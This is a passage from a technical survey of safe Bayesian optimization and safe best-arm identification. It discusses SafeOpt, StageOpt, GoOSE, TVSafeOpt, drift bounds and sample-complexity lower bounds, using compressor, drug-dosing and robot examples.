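*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the factor for the size of the set. It studies a related problem in which the safety limits are known but the learner doesn't know how a vehicle will respond to its controls. In every planning round before the learner stops, it collects at least one reading where its uncertainty is above a fixed tolerance. The total information limits how often this can happen over the whole run, so the number of rounds is at most on the order of βγ divided by the square of that tolerance, no matter how many times the set of safe policies grows.

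The reward-seeking version doesn't have to learn everything it safely could. It stops when the best reward possible under any plausible model is close enough to the reward it can secure under all of them. In exchange, its guarantee is looser. The final policy is within Kε of the best one reachable, where K is a constant above 10.

Prajapat and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs in the worst case on problems of this kind. For the very smooth functions described by the squared exponential kernel, their method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. For the rougher functions described by the Matérn kernel, the gap is larger, so a method that needs fewer samples may exist. The lower bound applies to learning unknown dynamics, so it doesn't establish how far SafeOpt is from optimal.

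Relying less on the Lipschitz constant preserves safety but makes near-optimality harder to prove. Adding the direct test replaces |R̄_0(S0)| + 1 in Sui and colleagues' bound with the total number of decisions, safe or not. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that full exploration is difficult to prove if the learner uses only the direct test.

Part of the difficulty is that the definition of the reachable set above depends on L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines a reachable set from the Gaussian process alone. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L · d(x, x′) with the kernel-based term from the previous section and proves that its algorithm stops in finite time at a near-optimal decision in the corresponding reachable set. This restores the near-optimality guarantee without requiring L, but the guarantee still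 requires B.

### Expanding first, or only where it helps

SafeOpt directly compares the widths of reward and safety intervals, which makes little sense if one is in degrees and the other in newtons. Rescaling the data is one remedy. StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. It first measures only expanders, until all their safety intervals are narrower than ε. It then follows the Safe-UCB rule, picking the certified decision with the highest upper reward bound. This rule is much less likely to get stuck once the safe set has finished growing.

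StageOpt's worst-case bound is no better than SafeOpt's. Its first-stage bound has the same factor for the size of the reachable set. The second-stage bound has no such factor, but with the numbers used above it still adds about 75,000 rounds. StageOpt's advantages are mainly practical. In tests on simulated functions, it expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good decisions sooner. The two stages can also collect different kinds of data. For example, a clinician could first ask a patient only about comfort and measure the treatment's benefit later.

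The paper reports such an application, with 564 trials of spinal cord stimulation over ten weeks to help a paralysed patient grip. The algorithm tried no unsafe stimulation pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and after about 400 it was finding better patterns than their own best choice. The result is impressive for a live medical setting, but it comes from one patient, with no other algorithm for comparison. The theorem also assumes that the patient's response stays the same for the whole ten weeks, which seems unlikely during rehabilitation.

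Expanding the safe set everywhere first wastes trials if most of it has low rewards, and a learner with few trials may run out before it starts to optimize. GoOSE, a 2019 method that Li and colleagues describe as goal-oriented, expands only as needed. An ordinary optimizer proposes a decision, and the learner measures it if it is already certified as safe. If the proposal is uncertified but might still be safe, the learner measures expanders that could help to certify it. If the learner can rule the proposal out, the optimizer proposes another. At the compressor station, if every proposal sent more gas through the first machine, the learner would not need to locate that machine's surge limit.

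### Separate safe regions

None of these methods is guaranteed to find a safe region that lies beyond a band of unsafe decisions. To reach one, the learner needs extra information, such as data from a similar system, or a relaxation of the rule that it must certify every decision as safe before trying it.

GoSafe (2021) and its successor GoSafeOpt (2023), which Li and colleagues cite for exploring disconnected regions, let a robot change settings during a trial. The robot starts with an uncertified setting, monitors its own state, and switches to a setting known to be safe before it reaches a state from which that setting could no longer keep it safe. If it completes the trial without switching, it has found a new safe setting, possibly far from all the others. This requires a danger that builds up slowly enough to notice and a backup that works from wherever the robot is, and neither condition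 holds for a drug that the patient has already swallowed.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead accepts some violations. Its algorithm, HDSafeBO, treats a decision as safe if the *upper* end of its safety interval is above the threshold, so it can go directly to a distant region that might be safe. The paper bounds the total violation, which is the sum of how far each unsafe trial falls below the threshold. It argues that in many applications a fair proportion of randomly chosen decisions would be safe. Where that is true and violations do little harm, the learner can search much more widely than SafeOpt.

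## Why optimality is harder to secure than safety

SafeOpt is safe from its first trial, but its recommendation can take hundreds of rounds to become near-optimal, and even then it is near-optimal only among the decisions SafeOpt could reach. Some reasons for this difference apply to any learner, while others depend on what the learner knows at the start.

### Safety without learning

Suppose an operator splits demand evenly among the compressors every day and never tries another setting. The station stays safe as long as the demand and the limits stay the same. Staying safe this way requires no Gaussian process, norm bound or data. After 1,000 readings with a noise level of 0.1, the operator knows the power consumption at that setting to within about 0.003, but may not know whether one of the other 215,999 triples would use a third less.

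Repeating a decision keeps the operator safe only because the operator starts with a safe one. A learner that started with a near-optimal decision could likewise secure optimality by repeating it. However, years at one setting without a surge are good evidence that the setting is safe, but no evidence that it is the best one.

### One bound or many

The learner can certify that x is safe using only a lower bound on each safety function at x, but to certify that x is ε-optimal, it must compare x with every alternative that might be safe. The lower reward bound at x must be no more than ε below the upper reward bound of each alternative. In the earlier example with decisions A to F, C was safe and had a reward of at least 0.6. D's reward could have been as high as 0.9, so C was guaranteed only to be within 0.3 of the best certified decision. F, which had no certificate, could have been even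 better.

The learner can sometimes show that a decision is near-optimal without measuring the alternatives. If rewards physically cannot exceed 0.9, for example, a decision worth at least 0.85 is within 0.05 of the best.

The learner could also rule out an alternative by proving it unsafe, but this is difficult when the learner tries only safe decisions. Suppose it relies only on the steepness bound L. If a measured decision x has upper safety bound u(x), the safety function at x′ is at most u(x) + L · d(x, x′). Since x is safe, a correct u(x) is never negative, so this limit is never negative either, and the learner cannot prove x′ unsafe. Doing so takes a stronger assumption, such as a known shape for the safety function.

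### Environments that look the same

Suppose a clinic can give an old drug, which it knows to be safe, or a new one. The results of the old drug carry no information about the new one, which could be any of the following:

| The new drug is | Reward of old drug | Reward of new drug | Safety value of new drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effective | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Toxic | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

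A learner that gives only the old drug sees the same data whether the new one is weak or effective. It therefore recommends the old drug with the same probability, p, in both cases. With ε = 0.1, that recommendation is right if the new drug is weak and wrong if it is effective, so the learner succeeds with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, however the learner analyzes the old drug's results.

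The learner has to try the new drug, and more than once if the results are noisy. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases, the learner must give a weak new drug at least 2σ² ln(1/(2.4δ)) / 0.6² times on average. For σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 12 times. If the two possible rewards were ten times closer together, this minimum would be a hundred times larger.

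Not knowing whether the new drug is toxic has no such effect on safety. A learner that never gives it is safe either way.

The learner faces a harder problem when a new drug could be either effective or toxic. Until it first gives the drug, its data are the same in both cases. To be safe, it can give or recommend a toxic drug with probability at most δ. The same limit must then apply to an effective drug, so the learner misses the better drug with probability at least 1 − δ. Data from more patients on the old drug won't help, though starting the new one at a low dose might. The same difficulty appears in environments with traps, where a mistake cannot be undone.

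When rewards are smooth, a learner can rule out some decisions without trying them. If rewards change by at most 2 per unit of distance, a decision 0.01 away from one worth 0.5 is worth at most 0.52, so a learner looking for a decision within ε = 0.1 of the best can skip it. The learner only has to investigate decisions whose reward could be more than ε above the best it has secured.

### The deadline and the benchmark

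SafeOpt guarantees safety in every round and near-optimality in every round from a deadline onwards. Li and colleagues guarantee only that at least one round up to the deadline is good, but SafeOpt shows that optimality guarantees aren't always this weak.

Some delay is unavoidable, as the drug example shows. A more practical problem is that the learner may not know when the deadline has passed, because the formula for the deadline includes the size of the reachable safe set. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, criticize SafeOpt for having no stopping condition that guarantees it has found the optimum. The criticism is fair for the algorithm as published, but Sui and colleagues' suggestion to stop once the relevant intervals are narrow partly answers it.

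The benchmark is a bigger concession, because it is the best decision reachable from S0 and not the best safe decision overall. Suppose the best safe reward is 0.6 on S0's side of an unsafe band and 0.95 on the far side. With ε = 0.1, a recommendation worth 0.55 satisfies the theorem, though it is 0.4 below the best safe decision. *GoSafe* (2021) can cross some of these bands, but it is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if that optimum is in its own reachable set.

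In general, no safe learner can guarantee finding the best safe decision anywhere, which was the original goal. The optimality theorem therefore uses a smaller benchmark, which makes it easier to prove. The safety theorem uses the real threshold, so it needs no such concession.

The concession matters less when the safe decisions form one unbroken range. Wang and colleagues study drugs whose side effects increase with the dose, so every dose below the limit is safe. If effects and side effects are proportional to the dose, a safe learner can identify the best drug. In a more general version, where both can follow curves, the learner is guaranteed to identify the best drug only if it may exceed the side-effect limit by a small amount.

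### What it costs to find the best option

In *best-arm identification*, a learner samples from a finite set of options, or "arms", and must name the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. Telling apart two mean rewards that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, as does deciding whether a mean is above or below a threshold that is Δ away.

In the proportional version of Wang and colleagues' problem, drug i at dose a has an average effect of aθᵢ and an average side effect of aμᵢ, which must not exceed γ. The largest safe dose is γ/μᵢ, so the best drug has the highest value of γθᵢ/μᵢ. Write Δᵢ for the amount by which drug i falls short of this value, and θ\* and μ\* for the best drug's constants. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and nothing else limits the dose, any method needs on average at least

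(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + θ\*²/μ\*² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²) / Δᵢ²

samples, where the sum runs over all drugs except the best.

If the numerator were only 1, this would be the usual expression for comparing rewards. The two ratios account for the added difficulty of locating the safety threshold. At the largest safe dose, n samples give an estimate of μᵢ with a typical error of μᵢ/(γ√n). The learner must divide by μᵢ to calculate the drug's best safe effect, so the error in that effect is about (θᵢ/μᵢ)/√n.

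For example, suppose γ = 1 and two drugs both have μ = 1, with θ = 2 for the better drug and θ = 1.5 for the other. Then Δ = 0.5, and the sum is 29 instead of 4. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound rises from about 6 samples to about 41.

This bound holds even for a learner that may use any safe dose from the beginning, so the extra term doesn't come from being careful. The learner needs to know the limits because they determine which drug is best. Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives only doses it has certified, and it matches the bound up to constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow as the drugs become harder to tell apart. One of those terms is 1/γ⁸, which is 100 million when the limit γ is 0.1, so the match is mainly informative when the drugs are very similar.

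*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which avoiding unsafe choices more than doubled the average number of samples needed. The most informative of four arms was safe only at half strength or less. A standard method that ignored safety took 1,915 samples on average, and 93.5 percent of its choices were unsafe. The safe version took 4,254 and made no unsafe choices. Sampling an arm at half strength halves the signal but not the noise, so each sample gives about a quarter as much information. The numbers are averages over ten runs of one artificial problem, but the same loss of information should occur wherever safety forces a learner to sample at lower strength.

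### Ruling out the alternatives

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) lets the learner try unsafe options and requires only that its final answer be safe to within a small tolerance. The learner can then dismiss an alternative because its reward is too low or because it is unsafe.

In the paper's three-arm example, one arm is the best and clearly safe. A second has almost the same reward but is very unsafe, and a third is barely unsafe but has a much lower reward. If the large gaps are all 0.5 and the small ones 0.01, dismissing the very unsafe arm on safety takes on the order of 1/0.5² = 4 samples, as does dismissing the low-reward arm on reward. Dismissing either arm on its small gap would take about 10,000. The larger of an arm's two gaps therefore determines how many samples the learner needs to dismiss it.

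Camilleri and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, finding the best safe arm is no harder than finding the best arm without safety limits, apart from logarithmic factors. Most of the difficulty comes from comparing the arms. This result doesn't carry over to constrained Markov decision processes, where strictly forbidding violations by the final policy requires extra samples.

Reward and safety often need separate tests, such as one laboratory assay for a drug's potency and another for its toxicity. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed in this case. The learner must prove that the best option is safe, separate it from the next-best safe one, and rule out every option other than the best with whichever test needs fewer samples. With 100 options, one safety limit and all gaps equal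 to 0.1, the bound is 100 + 100 + 99 × 100 = 10,100 units, where a unit is 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) samples. Only 100 of those units are for proving that the best option is safe.

Identifying the best safe option always takes at least as much effort as proving that option safe. Proving safety can still account for most of that effort, because it requires checking every limit, whereas one broken limit is enough to prove an option unsafe. Suppose two safe options have rewards that differ by 0.5, and there are seven limits, each with a margin of 0.1. Comparing the rewards takes 4 units of effort per option, while proving the better option safe takes 700.

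The best order of testing also varies. In simulations with five options and three limits, Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with one that checks the safety of every option before looking at rewards. Checking safety first took 0.58 times as many samples as their algorithm when all four alternatives were unsafe, and 3.13 times as many when all four were safe.

### Checking an answer and finding it

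Camilleri and colleagues' lower bound covers only *verification*. It applies to a learner that already knows which arm is best, and which test takes fewer samples for each alternative, and needs only enough data to prove that the arm is best. The proof counts the samples from the true problem needed to rule out other problems in which the answer would be different. The sampling plan can be perfectly suited to the true problem, since the proof doesn't count the samples needed to find that plan.

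A learner has to find out what to test. Suppose an option breaks one of seven limits by a wide margin. Someone who knows which one can test it alone, but a learner that doesn't know will also use samples on the other six. With one limit, Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm matches their lower bound, up to constants and logarithms, at any δ. With several limits, it does so only as δ approaches zero, when proof takes so many samples that the ones used for searching hardly matter.

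At ordinary confidence levels, finding the best safe option may therefore take many more samples than these lower bounds. Camilleri and colleagues suspect that their lower bound is too low and that the number of samples required is close to what their algorithm needs. Cai and Kandasamy leave the minimum number of samples for the search as an open question.

### Without a safe start

So far, every learner that had to keep its trials safe had an initial safe set. Without one, safety becomes the harder goal. Suppose that 10 of 100 settings are unsafe and the learner doesn't know which. If it picks one at random, its first trial has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, and any fixed choice could be unsafe. It can't reduce this risk by learning, because it has no data yet.

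Finding the optimum doesn't require a safe starting point if unsafe trials are acceptable. Ordinary Bayesian optimization can then begin anywhere, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that it provably finds the global optimum of a sufficiently regular function eventually.

Methods that keep every trial safe rely on being given a safe starting point. Wang and colleagues assume a safe dose of every drug, and Shang and colleagues assume a strength at which every arm is safe. In 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* still listed a given initial safe set among the key assumptions of safe methods.

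Even from a safe start, the learner cannot safely try anything new if the safety function can jump by any amount between neighbouring decisions. SafeOpt rules out such jumps by assuming a bound on the function's norm, but this bound is hard to justify for a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms that depend on this bound are safe in practice.

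That objection also applies to the optimality theorem, which uses the same bound. But if a learner settles on a poor setting, the operator can resume the search later and lose only some reward, whereas a norm bound that is too small may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

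## When the environment drifts and then settles

SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has ever computed for each decision, so once it certifies a decision as safe, it never withdraws the certificate. This is sound only while the safety functions stay the same. If wear raises a compressor's surge limit, a flow that was safe in the first week may be unsafe by the tenth, and SafeOpt will still list it as safe.

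TVSafeOpt, the algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on the compressor model, lets certificates expire. Earlier work also treated safety as a function of time. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) used a Gaussian process over space and time, and versions of SafeOpt and GoOSE can take time as an extra input. According to Li and colleagues, those versions need a known safe set for every moment, whereas TVSafeOpt needs one only at the start.

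### How certificates expire

TVSafeOpt uses a kernel that covers time as well as decisions:

exp(−d²/2w²) · exp(−(t − t′)²/2v²)

Here w is the length scale for decisions and v is the length scale for time, in rounds. A reading from v rounds ago is as informative as a fresh reading at a decision one length scale away. In the earlier example with a single reading of 1, the mean at the measured decision falls from 0.99 to 0.60 after v rounds, and the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.80. With a multiplier of 2.56, the lower bound drops from 0.73 to −1.45, so the model alone would no longer certify the decision.

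The algorithm also uses a *drift bound*, L(t), which is the most that the reward or any safety function can change at any decision between round t and round t + 1. The user has to supply it. The lower bound in each round is the better of last round's bound, reduced by the drift bound, and the bound from the current model:

l_t(x) = max{ l_{t−1}(x) − L(t−1), μ(x) − √β σ(x) }

If v is 15 rounds and the drift bound is 0.01 per round, the lower bound of 0.73 falls only to 0.58 in that time. An old certificate can therefore remain valid after the model's confidence in it has dropped, provided the drift bound is right. The upper bounds rise in the same way.

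To certify x′, the learner needs, for each safety function, some x in the previous safe set with

l_t(x) − L_x · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0,

where L_x is the limit on steepness that earlier sections called L. With L_x = 2 and L(t) = 0.05, a lower bound of 0.5 certifies decisions within 0.225, compared with 0.25 in a stationary problem. A decision can renew its own certificate only while its lower bound is at least L(t). Without new data, a bound of 0.5 lasts nine more rounds at this rate, and in the tenth the decision drops out unless a neighbour certifies it.

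The safe set can therefore shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Either no decision is safe any longer, or the margins have excluded those that are, and the algorithm cannot tell which. Stopping may be acceptable for a compressor station, which can shut down, but a drone in the air still needs some setting for its controller.

To prove that every certified decision is safe during drift, again with probability at least 1 − δ, Li and colleagues add one step to SafeOpt's proof. If last round's interval contained the true value, and the value has since moved by at most L(t−1), then the widened interval still contains it. It follows that

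c(x′, t) ≥ c(x, t) − L_x · d(x, x′) ≥ l_t(x) − L_x · d(x, x′) ≥ L(t) ≥ 0.

Safety in the current round requires only that this value be at least zero. For every certified decision it is at least L(t), so the decision will also be safe one round later. This is useful to an operator who holds a setting until the next reading arrives.

### The price of not knowing that change has stopped

The near-optimality theorem covers only a stationary problem. Its deadline k* comes from the same formula as SafeOpt's, but with the new kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, in some round k ≤ k*,

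f(x̂_k) ≥ max f(x) over R̄_{ε + L̄}(S0), minus ε,

where L̄ is an upper bound on the sum of all the drift bounds over the run. SafeOpt's benchmark is R̄_ε(S0), so in effect the allowance for drift counts as extra measurement error.

This allowance adds up quickly. A drift bound of 0.01 per round gives L̄ = 2 over 200 rounds. If no safety function ever exceeds 2, no decision has enough margin to certify another, and the comparison set is just S0, so the theorem guarantees only a decision about as good as the best one the operator started with. If the user allows the same drift for only 20 rounds and sets L(t) to zero afterwards, L̄ is 0.2.

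Even 0.2 can be too much. Suppose the five decisions in the earlier line, spaced 0.1 apart, have safety values of 0.44, 0.40, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.60. S0 contains only the first decision, and the parameters are L_x = 2 and ε = 0.05.

| Total allowed drift, L̄ | Safety value needed to certify the next decision | Comparison set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | all five decisions |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | the first three |
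| 0.2 | 0.45 | the first only |

L̄ depends on how much change the user allowed for, which could be far more than the actual change. A problem that never changes still has L̄ = 2 if the user allowed 0.01 per round for 200 rounds. Li and colleagues consider a tight L̄ reasonable when a system moves slowly to a new stationary state, but to justify one, the user has to know in advance when the change will stop. If the change continues after L(t) reaches zero, the safety theorem no longer applies. Past data can't show that the change has stopped for good, because a thousand steady readings are consistent with a change that begins in the next round.

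The sum appears because the proof compares TVSafeOpt's lower bounds with those of a hypothetical learner that never lowers a bound. The gap between the two grows by at most L(t) in each round, so it never exceeds L̄. This limit assumes the worst case, in which no later reading restores a bound that has fallen. A learner that keeps measuring can often do better, since a fresh and accurate reading replaces the old bound, leaving only the current L(t) to subtract. The loss in practice is probably smaller than L̄ suggests, but this is hard to prove because a decision certified in one round can drop out in the next. For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only one good round.

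### Gaps in the theorem

The following objections do not come from Li and colleagues, but they follow from the paper's definitions and proofs.

The theorem assumes that the functions are constant between two times, but it doesn't require that period to last k* rounds. The proof uses the same constant functions in every round from the start to k*, so strictly it covers a problem that has already settled when learning begins, although the learner doesn't know this. If the system drifts first, the count should start when the drift ends, and the functions have to stay constant until the deadline. In the earlier stationary example, the formula gave about 207,000 rounds for 50 reachable decisions. A plant that is steady for one season and allows one trial a day would have changed again long before that.

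Drift can also make S0 unsafe. The comparison set always includes S0, so the theorem would then compare the recommendation with decisions that the learner must not use. This happens in the paper's synthetic problem, where the starting decision is unsafe by round 30. A natural fix is to replace S0 with the learner's safe set at the end of the drift, but that set depends on the data and may be tiny or empty.

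The algorithm can lose every decision in S0 even when the environment doesn't change. It initially gives each of these decisions a lower bound of L(0). One round later, the drift allowance reduces this bound to zero, but a decision needs a bound of at least L(1) to be certified as safe again. The safe set therefore remains nonempty only if the first reading certifies at least one decision. Suppose the only known safe decision has a safety value of 0.2, the noise level is 0.1 and the multiplier is 2.56. A typical first reading gives a lower bound of about −0.06, so the safe set becomes empty and the algorithm stops. SafeOpt would have kept the decision and measured it again.

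The proof relies on a lemma from SafeOpt that the safe set never loses its initial decisions, but the lemma's argument no longer works once the test includes an allowance for drift. This step would be sound if every decision in S0 were known to have a safety value of at least L̄, which would also keep S0 safe throughout the allowed drift. That is a strong assumption about the starting set, though, particularly when L̄ is 2.

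For small ε there may be no deadline. The formula gives one only if k*/(βγ) reaches b₁(N + 1)/ε², where N is the number of decisions that a learner with perfect measurements could reach. With an ordinary kernel it eventually does, because the information gain γ grows so slowly. With a kernel that forgets, two readings of the same decision taken three time length scales (3v rounds) apart have a correlation of only about 0.01, so the later one supplies almost as much information as the first. A learner can collect such readings for as long as it runs, so γ grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, and k*/(βγ) never rises above a fixed limit.

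In the synthetic experiment, v is 15 for the safety function. Counting only one reading every 45 rounds, the condition can hold only if

ε² ≥ 4β(N + 1)/45,

whatever the noise level. With 50 reachable decisions and β = 1, the smallest possible value when B = 1, this means that ε must be at least 2.1. But a function with a norm of 1 lies between −1 and 1, so every decision is within 2 of the best one anyway. To allow ε = 0.1, the time length scale would have to be at least 6,800 rounds.

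The norm bound B causes a related problem, because the norm now measures variation over time as well. In this kernel's function space, even a constant function's norm grows with the number of rounds. With v = 15, a function that stays at 1 has a norm of at least 7 after 2,000 rounds and at least 23 after 20,000. A value of B that is valid for a short run may therefore be too small for a long one, which would undermine the safety theorem too. Raising B to fix this increases β, which pushes the deadline further out of reach.

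A larger v reduces all these effects, but it means assuming that the functions change more slowly. The user can also switch to an ordinary kernel once the system has settled, if they can tell when that is.

### Two experiments on problems that keep changing

Li and colleagues tested TVSafeOpt on a synthetic problem and on the compressor model. In the synthetic problem, a decision is a point on a 100 by 100 grid, and the safe region is a circle of radius 1. The circle's centre moves a distance of 1 along a line and back every 50 rounds. The reward for every decision rises by 0.01 per round, so the ranking of decisions never changes, and the best safe decision changes only because the circle moves.

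In the compressor problem, demand, pressure and wear vary over about 80 days, and each run starts from an even split of the demand or a point near it.

The paper exists as a preprint and as a version for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The results differ between the two, though they point the same way:

| TVSafeOpt compared with SafeOpt | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic problem: cumulative regret | 77.3% lower | 66.9% lower |
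| Compressors: unsafe decisions in the safe set | 73.9% fewer | 70.4% fewer |
| Compressors: cumulative regret | 74.9% higher | 42.1% higher |

The preprint by Li and colleagues gives these percentages without error bars. For the conference version, they averaged over five runs of the synthetic problem and ten of the compressor problem, with different starting sets. The synthetic regret figure has a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points. The later figures are better to use, and the fall from 74.9 to 42.1 percent suggests that the regret penalty depends heavily on the details of the runs.

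On the synthetic problem, TVSafeOpt had 99.99 percent fewer violations than SafeOpt and lower regret. SafeOpt treats readings from different stages of the cycle as if they described one fixed function, which makes its estimates of both reward and safety less accurate. TVSafeOpt's certified sets covered 21 percent less of the true safe region, but they covered enough for it to follow the best safe decision fairly closely.

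Because TVSafeOpt was more cautious on the compressors, it covered 39.3 percent less of the true safe region than SafeOpt did and used more power. A third method, which was given straight-line approximations of the compressor charts, had far lower regret than either, but it labeled many more unsafe decisions as safe. TVSafeOpt made 96.8 percent fewer of these errors than the third method but had 178.3 percent more regret.

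The compressor violations in these comparisons are unsafe decisions in the *safe set*, most of which the learner never tried. The 70.4 percent reduction therefore shows that TVSafeOpt's certificates were more reliable, not that there were 70.4 percent fewer surges. With valid constants, however, the theorem would allow no unsafe decisions in that set in most runs.

Neither experiment tests the near-optimality theorem, because neither problem ever becomes stationary. Li and colleagues say that the synthetic results support it, because TVSafeOpt came close to the best reward when the reward was changing slowly. That is encouraging, but the theorem would guarantee very little on this problem. The published formulas imply that the smallest drift bound valid over the whole grid peaks at about 0.38 per round and adds up to about 12 over one cycle, while the safety function never exceeds 1. So if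 the circle stopped moving after one cycle, the theorem would still compare the learner only with S0.

The experiments probably used the version of the algorithm described in the appendix, which has no Lipschitz constants and relies on the direct test alone. Li and colleagues never say outright that they ran it, but they call these modifications necessary for practical implementation, and they list kernel settings and noise levels for each experiment without giving values for L_x or L(t). This version's certificates are still valid if B is large enough, but the near-optimality theorem doesn't cover it. If the experiments did use it, they provide little evidence about how much subtracting a drift bound hurts performance.

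### When the change never stops

Restricting the theorem to settled problems may look like a weakness of the proof, but some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. A common model of drift mixes a little of a new random function into the reward in each round:

f_{t+1} = √(1 − r) f_t + √r g_{t+1}

Here each g is a fresh draw from the same Gaussian process, and r is the drift rate. With r = 0.01, the correlation between the current reward function and a later one falls to one half after 138 rounds. *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that under this model the best possible regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. So even without safety limits, a learner can't bring its average loss down to zero. At best, its average loss will be small when the drift is slow.

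Mandl and Kekkonen (2026) show in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* that, for the squared exponential kernel and ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret per round is at most on the order of r^(1/4), where r is the drift rate. Slowing the drift by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

Their proof depends on a tighter bound on information gain. They divide the run into blocks short enough that the function hardly changes within each one. For this kernel the best block length is about r^(−1/2), or 100 rounds when r = 0.0001. Each block supplies about as much information as it would if the function were stationary, and the total is at most the sum over all blocks. Information gain per round is then at most on the order of r^(1/2), compared with r^(1/3) in the original analysis of this model. Total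 information still grows in proportion to time, as it does with TVSafeOpt's kernel, but slowly when the drift is slow. Applying the same method to TVSafeOpt's kernel might show more precisely which values of ε have a finite deadline.

Mandl and Kekkonen also show that the multiplier on the standard deviation can stay constant over time. Earlier analyses increased it so that every interval would be right in every round. Their analysis instead allows a small chance of failure in each round. In the rare rounds when the intervals fail, the learner loses at most the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. In simulations with 400 possible decisions and 10,000 rounds, many constant values gave lower average regret than a schedule that increased over time. The best constant β rose from about 2.1 at a drift rate of 0.1 to about 6.4 at a rate of 0.001.

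This saving doesn't apply to safety. If intervals fail in one round out of a hundred, the average reward barely drops, but a single failure could cause a surge. A safe learner therefore still needs its safety intervals to hold in all rounds at once. The results of Mandl and Kekkonen also require a known drift rate and include no safety constraints.

### Slowly changing convex constraints

Much of TVSafeOpt's difficulty comes from relying on old readings. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) studies an easier setting that avoids this problem, because the learner sees each round's full reward and safety functions after picking its decision. The problem is also convex, so any point on the line between two safe decisions is itself safe, and there are no separate safe regions to find.

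If the safety function changes by at most L per round, the simplest method is to choose the decision that would have been best last round among those whose safety value was then at least L. Its safety value can have fallen by at most L since then, so it is still safe. Every trial is certain to be safe if the first decision is safe and the drift bound is correct. Hamoud and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first of its kind for changing constraints.

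The benchmark is also more demanding than TVSafeOpt's because it is the best safe decision in each round, not restricted to a reachable set. When the rewards are strongly curved, regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f bounds the total change in the reward and V_g = LT bounds the total change in the safety function. (Corruption bounds for CMDPs also depend on a total amount of change.) With T = 10,000, L = 0.0001 and V_f = 1, the bound is about 141, ignoring constants, or 0.014 per round. With L = 0.01, it is about 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Average regret tends to zero only if L, the per-round drift bound, shrinks as the run gets longer.

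The simple method has to solve a full constrained problem every round. Hamoud and colleagues also give a method that needs less computation. It adds a penalty for approaching the safety limit and adjusts the penalty's weight one step at a time. The weight may fall only by a small step when the last decision had margin to spare, but has to rise by a large step when the margin was too thin. No single step size satisfies both requirements, so the algorithm switches between two.

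The method that needs less computation has the same regret bound as the simple method when rewards are strongly curved. Without that curvature, the bounds become (V_f + V_g)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for the simple method and (V_f + V_g)^(1/7) T^(6/7) for the other. In the example with L = 0.0001, these are about 585 and 3,000. Nobody knows how much of this increase is necessary, because Hamoud and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work.

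The learner loses little reward by not knowing that the change has stopped. The analysis assumes that in every round some decision has a safety value of at least G. If the learner moves a fraction L/G of the way from the best decision towards that one, convexity guarantees a safety margin of L. The reward falls by at most the product of L/G, the steepness of the reward and the width of the decision set. With L = 0.01, G = 0.5 and the other two equal to 1, the simple method loses at most 0.02 per round after the problem settles. It subtracts L only once, from a function just revealed to it, so the allowance doesn't accumulate. TVSafeOpt gets one noisy reading per function in each round, and its theorem has to allow for L̄ = 2 after 200 rounds of the same drift.

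### Detecting a change and starting again

A learner can also assume that nothing is changing until the data suggest otherwise. Brunzema and colleagues run an ordinary Gaussian process optimizer and compare each new reading y at x with the model's prediction. If n rounds have passed since the last restart, the learner discards all its data and starts again when

|y − μ(x)| > a (σ(x) + σ_noise), where a = √(2 ln(π²n²/(3δ_B))).

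While the function stays the same, the chance of any false alarm is at most δ_B. The user doesn't need to know the rate of change, and the rule can respond to both gradual drift and sudden jumps.

However, the threshold for a restart is high. With δ_B = 0.1, a noise level of 0.1 and n = 10, a is about 4. At a decision where the standard deviation is 0.1, the reading has to differ from the prediction by 0.8 to cause a restart. If the reading measured safety, the rule would usually miss a fall from 0.5 to −0.2. Where the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is 4.4. The rule also checks only the decision the learner has just tried, so a change elsewhere can't cause a restart until the learner tries a decision there.

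Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, combine this rule with SafeOpt. When the alarm goes off, their algorithm switches to a backup controller, empties the safe set and begins exploring again from the backup. They prove that it stays safe under three main conditions:

- The alarm detects every change that matters.
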